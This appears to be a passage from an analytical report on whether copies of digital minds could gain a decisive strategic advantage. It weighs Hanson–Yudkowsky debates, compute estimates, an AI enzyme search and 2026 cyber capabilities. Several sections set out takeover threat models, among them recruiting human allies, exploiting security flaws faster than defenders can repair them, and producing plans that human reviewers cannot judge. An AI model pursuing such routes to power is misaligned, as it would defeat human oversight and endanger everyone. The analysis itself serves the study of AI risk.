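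A child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. Sotala puts the cost of the first 18 years at over $200,000 in the United States. A digital mind can be copied quickly, for only the cost of the hardware to run it. This assumes that enough hardware is available and that each copy earns more than it costs. The economist Robin Hanson argues that owners would keep making copies until competition drove wages down to the cost of the machines.

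Today's systems have this advantage. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. A copy can also work all 168 hours of the week, compared with an employee's 40.

Sotala's assumption that a digital mind could run on home computers now looks less plausible. He estimated that a mind able to hack as well as the best malware writers could make about 12,000 copies of itself on other people's computers. He assumed that a mind might need only 10^13 operations a second and that home computers would become a hundred times as powerful. A model like Kimi K2.6 needs about 500 gigabytes of fast memory for its parameters alone, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Unauthorised copies of a model that size would probably have to run in data centres, which are fewer and better guarded than home computers.

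Copies should also understand each other well. Sotala describes misunderstanding as a mismatch between the concepts that two people attach to the same words. Copies of one model attach the same concepts to words, so a short note between them can convey more than one between strangers. Better communication between different minds would require developers to understand and modify how those minds represent concepts, which they can do only to a limited extent in 2026.

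Copies that share concepts still have to work out what to put in a note to each other. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the example of an economist and a physicist whose fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. They could discover the connection by explaining their work to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the time. Two copies that have read different files face the same difficulty, though they need to explain only what they have learned since training.

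Bostrom adds that copies with a common goal would not waste effort on rivalry the way people in large groups do. But copies don't automatically share a goal, since each copy in use today has its own instructions and may be working for a different customer.

The last item is the transfer of skills. Sotala imagines minds that share skills as modules, so that only one of them has to master each skill. This works only if a skill can be cleanly separated from the rest of the mind. Developers can train a small set of extra parameters for a particular kind of work and load it into any copy of the same model. Moving a skill between two different models is much harder, because the same parameter has a different function in each. More often, developers train a new version and replace the old one everywhere.

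### Pooling what each copy learns

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks shared learning is a major advantage of digital minds. His argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) starts from the fact that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but in return can run exactly the same model on physically different machines.

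Identical copies can therefore learn from different data and combine the results. Each copy works out how it would change every parameter to absorb what it has just seen. All the copies then make the average change:

new value = old value + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/*n*

where Δ₁ is the change the first copy would make to that parameter, and so on. This works because a given parameter does the same job in every copy. People can't do it, since no two brains have the same neurons connected in the same way, and a list of one person's connection strengths would mean nothing in another person's head. A physicist has to turn what she knows into sentences, and the economist has to rebuild it from them.

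In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a person talking without a break would need about 800 years to convey that much.

This comparison fairly measures the channel's capacity, but it exaggerates how much the copies learn. Suppose each of a thousand copies reads a different 500-word page. English carries about one bit per character, so a page holds roughly 3,000 bits and all the pages together about 3 million. The copies may exchange a trillion bits, but those bits can't carry more than about 3 million bits of new information from the pages. Averaging also dilutes rare facts. If only one copy in a thousand has read a fact, the resulting change to a parameter is divided by a thousand unless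 developers compensate with larger steps. Still, a copy that learns a fact doesn't have to decide who would want to know it, which was the economist and physicist's problem.

Developers already use this method in training. They put the same model on many groups of chips, give each group different text and combine the resulting changes to the model's parameters. This lets one model learn from trillions of words in a few months. Once the model is in use, its parameters ordinarily stay fixed, so the thousands of copies running on a given day do not share learning in Hinton's sense.

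Agents mostly share what they learn by writing messages or saving files. At 35 tokens a second and about 4.5 bits a token, an agent writes at about 160 bits a second, only four times the rate of speech. The gain comes from reading, since a thousand copies can each read the file in a fraction of a second. But agents find it about as hard as people do to pass on tacit skill.

Later retraining gives every copy the benefit of what the others learned, including some of what no agent wrote down. Bostrom pictured a billion copies periodically synchronising their databases, so that each would know what any of them had learned in the previous hour. In 2026 the delay is more like weeks or months, and many customers don't want their work used for retraining.

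### Shared blind spots

If a fact is missing from a model's parameters, every copy lacks it, and every copy shares any false belief the model picked up in training. Copies still differ a little, because they choose their words partly at random and each has its own context window. Taking a vote among several copies therefore removes careless slips, but not mistakes that they all make.

Suppose each copy gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. If the errors were independent, a majority of eleven copies would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But suppose half of those errors come from a shared gap in knowledge, so that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions. The majority is then wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Their agreement is also misleading, because people would naturally trust eleven identical answers more than one.

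Estimates of a quantity follow a similar rule. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* copies is as good as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is also ten.

Two results already described give some indication of how serious this is. When Bojie Li let models reason before answering, their scores on the most obscure facts did not improve. Extra copies would probably not have helped either, because they would draw on the same parameters. Hong, at Epoch AI, found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a copy may be too lenient when reviewing another copy's work. Neither result directly measures the correlation between copies, which is bound to vary from task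 to task.

Human experts share blind spots too, since they read the same textbooks, and Sotala notes that organisations are prone to groupthink. But a hospital's staff did not all have exactly the same education. An AI's owner can add some variety by mixing models from different companies, though these learned from much of the same text. It is likely to help more to give copies different evidence, or a test that does not depend on their opinion, such as running the code.

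These considerations suggest that a team of agents should beat a single agent when the work divides into independent parts, when there is too much material for one context window, or when checking an answer is easier than finding one. A single agent should do better when each step depends on details of the previous one, because every handover between agents leaves something out.

### The search for an enzyme

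A biological search in September 2026 was close to ideal for a team. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents had found a previously undescribed system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a gene-editing tool in which a row of repeats in the DNA stores the guides that direct an enzyme to the place it cuts.

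*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by AI agents through a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents were asked to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks during the search. They recovered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The search took 949 sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours.

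An agent made the discovery while following a side line of investigation. Reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

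The sessions averaged about 227,000 tokens each, which fits easily into a million-token context window, but the whole search would have filled that window more than 200 times. So one agent could not have held it all at once. That doesn't show that 949 sessions were better than one agent working for longer and keeping good notes. Testing that would require giving both approaches the same number of tokens.

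Epoch AI's figures can be used to roughly convert the search into human working days. It comes to about 900 days if a day of human thought equals 240,000 tokens, or 27 to 270 days if we use the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks. The agents finished the search in less than a day.

Another team may have made the discovery first, however. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reported that the team first came across the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo viruses that carry them. The team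 had known about the repeats for over a year but had published nothing. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he can't demonstrate it. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN the two findings were "essentially the same", but thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than Anthropic's account implied.

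Some evidence supports that suspicion. Four of the six authors of Anthropic's report are senior molecular biologists. Bot Mutiny notes that the report describes a search that ran without human intervention, then an analysis that the authors directed while Claude wrote and ran the code. Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". A widely shared post quoted in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

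Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence who found what first. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents took less than a day to find a pattern that specialists had noticed during several years of work, though the specialists were not looking for it all that time. The agents could not have learned of the Copenhagen work from their literature search, because it was unpublished. The dispute also shows a limit on shared learning. If Anthropic keeps user transcripts out of training, as it says, what one copy learns in a Copenhagen laboratory does not reach the others, and customers have good reason to want this.

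### How many copies could run?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers. The company could run about 10^25 operations a day for its users, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens at 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Usage figures suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch used an estimate of 19 trillion and divided it by the number of tokens in a working day. The human figure of 240,000 tokens gives 80 million workers, while the number GPT-5 uses gives 2.4 to 24 million.

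The combined estimate has a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain. It also counts workers only on tasks that AI can do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026, based partly on AI companies' revenue. The two estimates don't really agree, despite their similar size, because the combined estimate covers only one company.

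The number of copies that can run at once depends heavily on how much each has to read. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of all AI computing power, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if requests were short. If each request came with 128,000 tokens of context, as an agent's might, they could have produced 500 million. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 570 million copies with short requests or 14 million with long ones.

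Capacity has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects chips better suited to running agents. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months. If OpenAI's capacity had grown at the same rate, its 7 million workers would have become about 32 million a year later, assuming newer models need no more tokens for the same work.

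These copies are already serving paying customers, so an owner who wanted a million of them for one research project would have to divert them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, faster than supply.

### From one expert to a whole field

Having many copies helps less against a bigger rival, because a bigger rival already splits up its work. Take the 100-hour task again, and suppose each copy is as good and as fast as a human expert. A thousand copies finish in 5.1 hours, 19.6 times faster than one expert. A team of ten experts needs 14.5 hours, so the copies are only 2.8 times faster than the team. An organisation that can put a thousand people on the task also needs 5.1 hours, so the number of copies gives no advantage over it.

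The advantage from speed doesn't shrink in this way. If each copy works four times as fast as a person, the thousand copies also outperform the thousand people by a factor of four. The formula leaves out a further gain that copies may get from handing work to each other with fewer misunderstandings.

A system therefore needs enough knowledge and judgement to exceed one expert, and enough reliability to finish the job, but it doesn't need many copies. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts, but in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any of its tasks. Systems in 2026 exceed one expert on some well-defined problems but fall short in many ordinary jobs. More copies won't close that gap if they all make the same errors of judgement.

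Teams of specialists exist partly because no member knows enough alone. A single system that knew all their fields would avoid many of the meetings, and tens of copies would match the team's size. To replace the team, it would also have to keep track of a project for weeks and catch its own mistakes as reliably as colleagues with different training catch each other's. In the enzyme search, the system did the work of a sizeable team for a day on a task that suited it, and then people took over.

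The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and by Epoch AI's central estimate, OpenAI alone had enough hardware in 2025 to run more AI workers than that. The number of copies is therefore no longer the main obstacle to matching a large organisation. A system would also need the organisation's local knowledge, much of which nobody has recorded. It would need to work for months or years without losing track of what it was doing, and to learn on the job faster than by waiting for its next version.

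A research field is harder to compare because it works on many problems. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 10,000, so 7 million digital workers would outnumber them 700 to one. If 95 per cent of the work on a problem could be split among workers, 10,000 people would already get nearly all of the possible twentyfold speed-up. The extra copies would mainly allow more problems to be attempted at once.

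Mathematics has many separate problems, and OpenAI's October papers already cover more of them than one team could. In biology, a million copies could propose a million experiments, but they would have to share the world's laboratories with everyone else. A field also benefits when some of its members pursue ideas that the rest think are wrong, but with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, 7 million copies would supply only about ten independent opinions.

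## When would the advantage be decisive?

A general AI could outperform a large company and still lose to everyone else acting together. Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage big enough to overcome that opposition is "decisive strategic advantage". His definition, which Mateusz quotes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, requires enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination".

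How large an advantage must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dominating the world may be harder than destroying it, since a dominant power might also have to withstand every later attack. A system could therefore do terrible harm without a decisive advantage.

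The philosopher John Danaher, in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses the term "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over people. He shows why it matters with an argument that doom is likely if an AI more intelligent than people exists. According to the argument, such an AI is likely to be vastly more powerful than us and to have goals that conflict with ours, and doom is likely if anything has both that power and such goals. The thesis supports only the claim about power, so someone could accept it while expecting the AI's goals to be harmless.

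Danaher also connects the thesis to the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Such an explosion seems to need a smaller advantage, because a machine could be better than anyone at designing AI and still be unable to defeat an army. Danaher himself concludes that the advantages have to be of the right kind, and that a list of them isn't enough.

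### From knowing more to prevailing

Suppose a general AI has read all of chemistry and engineering and notices a way to make batteries at a tenth of the usual cost. For this to help it prevail over everyone else, the idea has to work, and finding that out usually takes experiments. Someone then has to build the factories, so the system needs either robots or people willing to do what it asks. The sales have to bring in enough money or influence to outweigh what its opponents have. And all this has to happen before rivals copy the battery or a government seizes the factories.

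Greater knowledge helps most with the idea and less with the later steps. If each of the four steps has an even chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has one chance in 16, or about 6 per cent. But a system with broad knowledge could try more than one plan. With ten such plans, the chance that at least one works would be 48 per cent if their failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a government that had seized one factory would watch for others.

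### One expert

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that no person can meaningfully compete at chess with software on an ordinary laptop. But experts can use software too. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person and a chess program playing as a team could consistently beat programs playing alone.

That did not last. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, described a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, with the help of an older program called Rybka, lost by 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish, the best program of the time. Chess ratings predict the stronger side's share of the points as

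1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. Stockfish's rating was about 240 points higher than Rybka's, so against Rybka alone it could expect 80 per cent of the points, or 3.2 out of 4. It did slightly better than that against Rybka and a grandmaster together. Four games are too few to prove much, but Naroditsky does not seem to have added a great deal.

An AI's advantage in a job becomes decisive only when an expert's help no longer improves the result, which will happen much sooner in some jobs than in others. A kidney specialist would have more to add than a chess expert, because a patient's notes don't include everything relevant in the way a chessboard does. Someone who has examined the patient can therefore be useful to an AI that knows far more medicine.

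### An organisation

Sotala attributes to Bach (2010) the argument that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents with more power and far more knowledge than any individual. On this view, general AI would make organisations more powerful but would not fundamentally change the situation individuals already face.

Sotala replies that organisations lack several advantages that a digital mind could have. They can do more at once by adding people, but they can't speed up or redesign their members' minds. They also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can divert them from their original goals.

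Part of the reason is that members have interests of their own. Suppose a partner in a firm of a thousand partners can do extra work that takes effort she values at £10 and earns the firm £100. If the partners share the money equally, she gets 10p, so she has no selfish reason to do it. Copies of one AI that cared only about the common goal would do the work without bonuses or supervisors.

Sotala's reply shows that an AI could outdo an organisation made up only of people. But organisations can also buy AI, and Bach's argument works fairly well if they can all buy much the same systems. Sotala also assumes that copies share a goal, which copies working for different customers in 2026 do not. An organisation made of copies might be easier to divert than a human one, because anyone who gained control of the parameters would control every copy. Still, it is not very reassuring to call the change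 one of degree, since a large enough difference in degree can decide a contest.

### A few insights or a mass of content?

Whether one system could overtake humanity as a whole depends partly on what makes a mind capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this on Hanson's blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thinks a small number of deep insights into how to build a mind could take a single AI far beyond everyone else, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from content, meaning a huge number of separate facts, skills and small improvements that no single project could produce.

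Sotala, who also wrote a summary of the debate, explains that Yudkowsky's case rests on feedback. He compares an AI that improves itself to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom causes an average of *k* others to split. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to another one *k* times as large. If *k* is below 1, the improvements add up to

1/(1 − *k*)

times the first one. That is twice as much when *k* is 0.5 and ten times as much when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky accepts that self-improvement can stall. A program that speeds up other programs can speed itself up once, and then has nothing left to improve. Eurisko, an early AI program that rewrote its own rules, also ran out of useful changes.

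Hanson answered by imagining a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools improve each other so quickly that it will soon dominate most industries. Few people would believe this. He gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would make people better at thinking, including better at building tools. Many of Engelbart's ideas are now in everyday use, but his team never became radically more productive than others and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

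Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of the work. If a team produces 1 per cent of the progress it relies on and gets the rest from outsiders, making the team 50 per cent more productive adds only 0.5 per cent to that progress. An AI that did most of its own research would keep far more of the benefit. The two men therefore agree about UberTool but disagree about how much of the world's work one project could take over. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of one group of research tasks unaided, but the company still depends on outsiders for its chips and most of the text its models learn from.

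Hanson also argues from history that first movers have gained less from each major advance. The first people with modern brains left descendants who replaced almost everyone else. The first farmers contributed only 20 to 50 per cent of the ancestry of later populations in the places he looked at. Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubts that its descendants make up more than half today, so industry at most roughly tripled its share. Western Europe gained more in wealth, but still did not take over the world. He thinks first movers gain less each time because others have become better at copying them and because everyone depends more on trade. The pattern is reasonable to notice, but it rests on only three cases, and only the first involved a new kind of mind.

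In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary of his own position, Hanson says that a takeover of the kind Yudkowsky describes would require an AI to go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined in a few weeks. He adds that the general advantages of running on computers don't count, because every team building AI would have them.

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the two men's predictions. ("FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden local jump in ability.) Hanson had high hopes for Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, which Yudkowsky rightly expected to fail. But Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, whereas progress has needed enormous amounts of computing. He also expected AI projects to struggle to use each other's improvements, but most developers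 have adopted the same basic design, the transformer. The review concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. Several commenters disagreed, partly because developers still train most new models from scratch instead of reusing what older ones have learned.

Better methods can matter more than hardware in some fields. Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

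Judging by language models, each man was partly right about knowledge. The models need a huge amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a developer can train a single model on most of the explicit part in a few months. Content is therefore a weaker barrier than it looked when Cyc's staff were typing in facts. Storing more facts also takes more hardware, which an AI can't get just by having a clever idea. Several companies train on much the same text, so the training text gives a model's owner little advantage over the others. Tacit and local knowledge are still spread across society and would be the hardest parts of Hanson's content for one project to collect.

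### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many technical jobs, including software engineering and hacking, but not to end up in charge. They think the contest to worry about is between an AI that pursues its own long-term plans and people who have the help of AI with only short-term goals. A goal is short-term in their sense if someone can judge its result, such as a bridge design, on its own merits. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

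Their main reason is that the future gets harder to predict the further ahead anyone looks. Beyond some point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, as with the weather.

They also think long-term planning is hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers can reward progress along the way, but only if someone knows how to recognise it.

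Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, those who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and those who became mayors about 0.6. They argue that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

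In the same data, however, chief executives' scores rose with firm size, which counts against the argument because running a large firm presumably involves more long-range planning. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees were only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Medical schools also select students by examination, whereas mayors don't have to pass one. And we may learn little from differences among Swedish men about a system well outside the human range.

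The best reply comes from AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains when a system is hard to predict, but argues that finding the best rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can still take a lot of skill. If chief executives also need charisma, companies may accept a little less intelligence to get it, which would explain the Swedish scores. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between a superintelligent AI and people with narrow AI tools may be smaller than expected, but that Barak and Edelman have not shown it to be close to zero.

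Long-term plans also don't have to depend on long-term predictions. A firm that responds a little better than its rival every week may be far ahead after ten years, even if neither could have forecast the tenth year. People with good short-term AI could also respond well every week, so their chances depend on how good their tools are and how much they slow those tools down. If an AI firm decides in a minute while its rival waits for a manager to read a report, the rival needs either much better decisions or a business in which an hour's delay rarely matters. Naroditsky's match suggests that people with slightly worse tools may lose by about as much as the tools would have lost alone.

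### How large and how long a lead?

Participants in Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that even then such a team would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. Another participant objected that a team need not match the whole economy if it can steal or defeat the most important armies. Christiano replied that AI seems better suited to productive work than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a very successful firm's assets than the reverse.

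History gives mixed evidence about how much superior power achieves. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. But a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Participants in Grace's group objected that the Spaniards also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies. One of them replied that an AI could have allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. This seems right, and it means an AI would hardly ever face humanity as a whole, because people are already divided and some would probably expect to gain by helping it.

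A lead also has to last long enough to use. If ability doubles every *D* months, and a rival is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments had been doubling about every three months. At that rate, a system with a six-month lead is four times as efficient as its rival. Being 10,000 times as efficient takes about 13.3 doublings, or a 40-month lead. If the doubling time fell to half a month, it would take a lead of less than seven months, and a lead that looks harmless today could be decisive. Efficiency at experiments is not the same as power, so these figures show only how strongly the result depends on the pace of progress. If the gain needed falls in proportion as the budget grows, a company with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain, which takes 20 months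 at the three-month rate.

Leads are short in 2026, partly because people can train a weaker model on a stronger one's output. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted that hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, and the best open models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind. But outsiders can't be sure how far ahead the leader is, because companies don't release everything they have. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, came from an unreleased model. A rival can copy a method only after learning about it, and a company that expected a decisive lead would have strong reason to keep its methods secret.

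### Software security in 2026

Computer security is a good test of whether a sudden lead in ability turns into power. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it first to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws. The evidence was less clear on how much better it was at finding them in practice.

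More people then started using AI to find security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, and says that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws. Since the total has more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too, to about 1,400. It is partly reassuring that attackers have not used AI to exploit a larger share.

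Repair has been slower. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a confirmed fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers have to check that a repair doesn't break something else. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

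A lead of about seven months did not give anyone control of the world's computers. It helped that the company with the lead chose to share its model with defenders, and we can't assume that the next one will. The slow repairs also show that defenders can fall behind even when they have the same tools. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and its owner has a 95 per cent chance of fixing each one in time. The chance of fixing them all is 0.6 per cent, and an attacker may need only one. Most flaws are not that serious, but an AI that found flaws much faster than people could repair them would gain from the delay even if everyone had a copy of it.

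### Work that people cannot judge

Defenders also have to recognise a threat, which is harder when the other side knows things they don't. Yudkowsky uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for when we can't hold all of an agent's options in our minds. We can hold them all in noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence couldn't make a move that surprised us. In chess we can list the legal moves but can't foresee which one a strong program will choose, and in the real world we can't list all the options.

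The advantage would be strongest where humans lack the relevant knowledge. Yudkowsky's example is a medieval person who wonders how people in the twentieth century might cool their houses. This person might think of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. But without knowing about electricity, or that gases cool as they expand, they would not recognise a blueprint of an air conditioner as an answer, and being cleverer would not help them much.

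A general AI that knew every field could put its human reviewers in a similar position. If it proposed a treatment that drew on kidney medicine, polymer chemistry and the genetics of gut bacteria, a hospital could ask a specialist in each field to check one part. But the danger might come from how the parts interact, and none of the specialists would know enough to see that. The hospital could then reject a good treatment or accept a harmful one.

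Barak and Edelman are more optimistic, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took thousands of years, but undergraduates can learn it today. Experts often work out after a game what a chess program was trying to do. But in both examples, people had time to learn, and undergraduates need years. Someone who has an hour to approve a plan may have to rely on the opinion of another AI, which could be mistaken in the same way as the first.

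People can still limit how much they have to understand. They can ask for a proof that a simple program can check, test a drug on cells before giving it to patients, or restrict a system to a few kinds of action. These precautions slow the system down, so a company in close competition has a reason to drop them. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would blindly follow an AI chief executive, but a board might do so if its competitors were doing it and making more money.

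### Having a reason to try

An actor that could prevail might not try to. For several years after 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not try to dominate the world with them. One participant in Grace's group thought it could have succeeded if it had used them without moral restraint. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942.

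According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks much of what holds people back might not apply to a machine. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because a second million pounds improves most people's lives less than the first. A machine that valued every extra pound equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the chance of winning rose to 51 per cent.

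Whether a machine would have values like that is a separate question from how much it knows. The outline *Superintelligence* gives Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A very capable system might therefore have almost any goal, but the thesis does not imply that the goal would be power. Barak and Edelman argue that training on short tasks will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is connected with doing well at those tasks. If they are right, a system trained to fix one program at a time would have no particular reason to plan for the next decade. Their argument is weaker for systems that developers train on long projects, because that training rewards planning ahead.

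An AI with no ambitions of its own could still give a decisive advantage to whichever government or company controlled it. Mateusz describes Americans who expect general AI to bring lasting superiority and therefore want their country to build it before China does.
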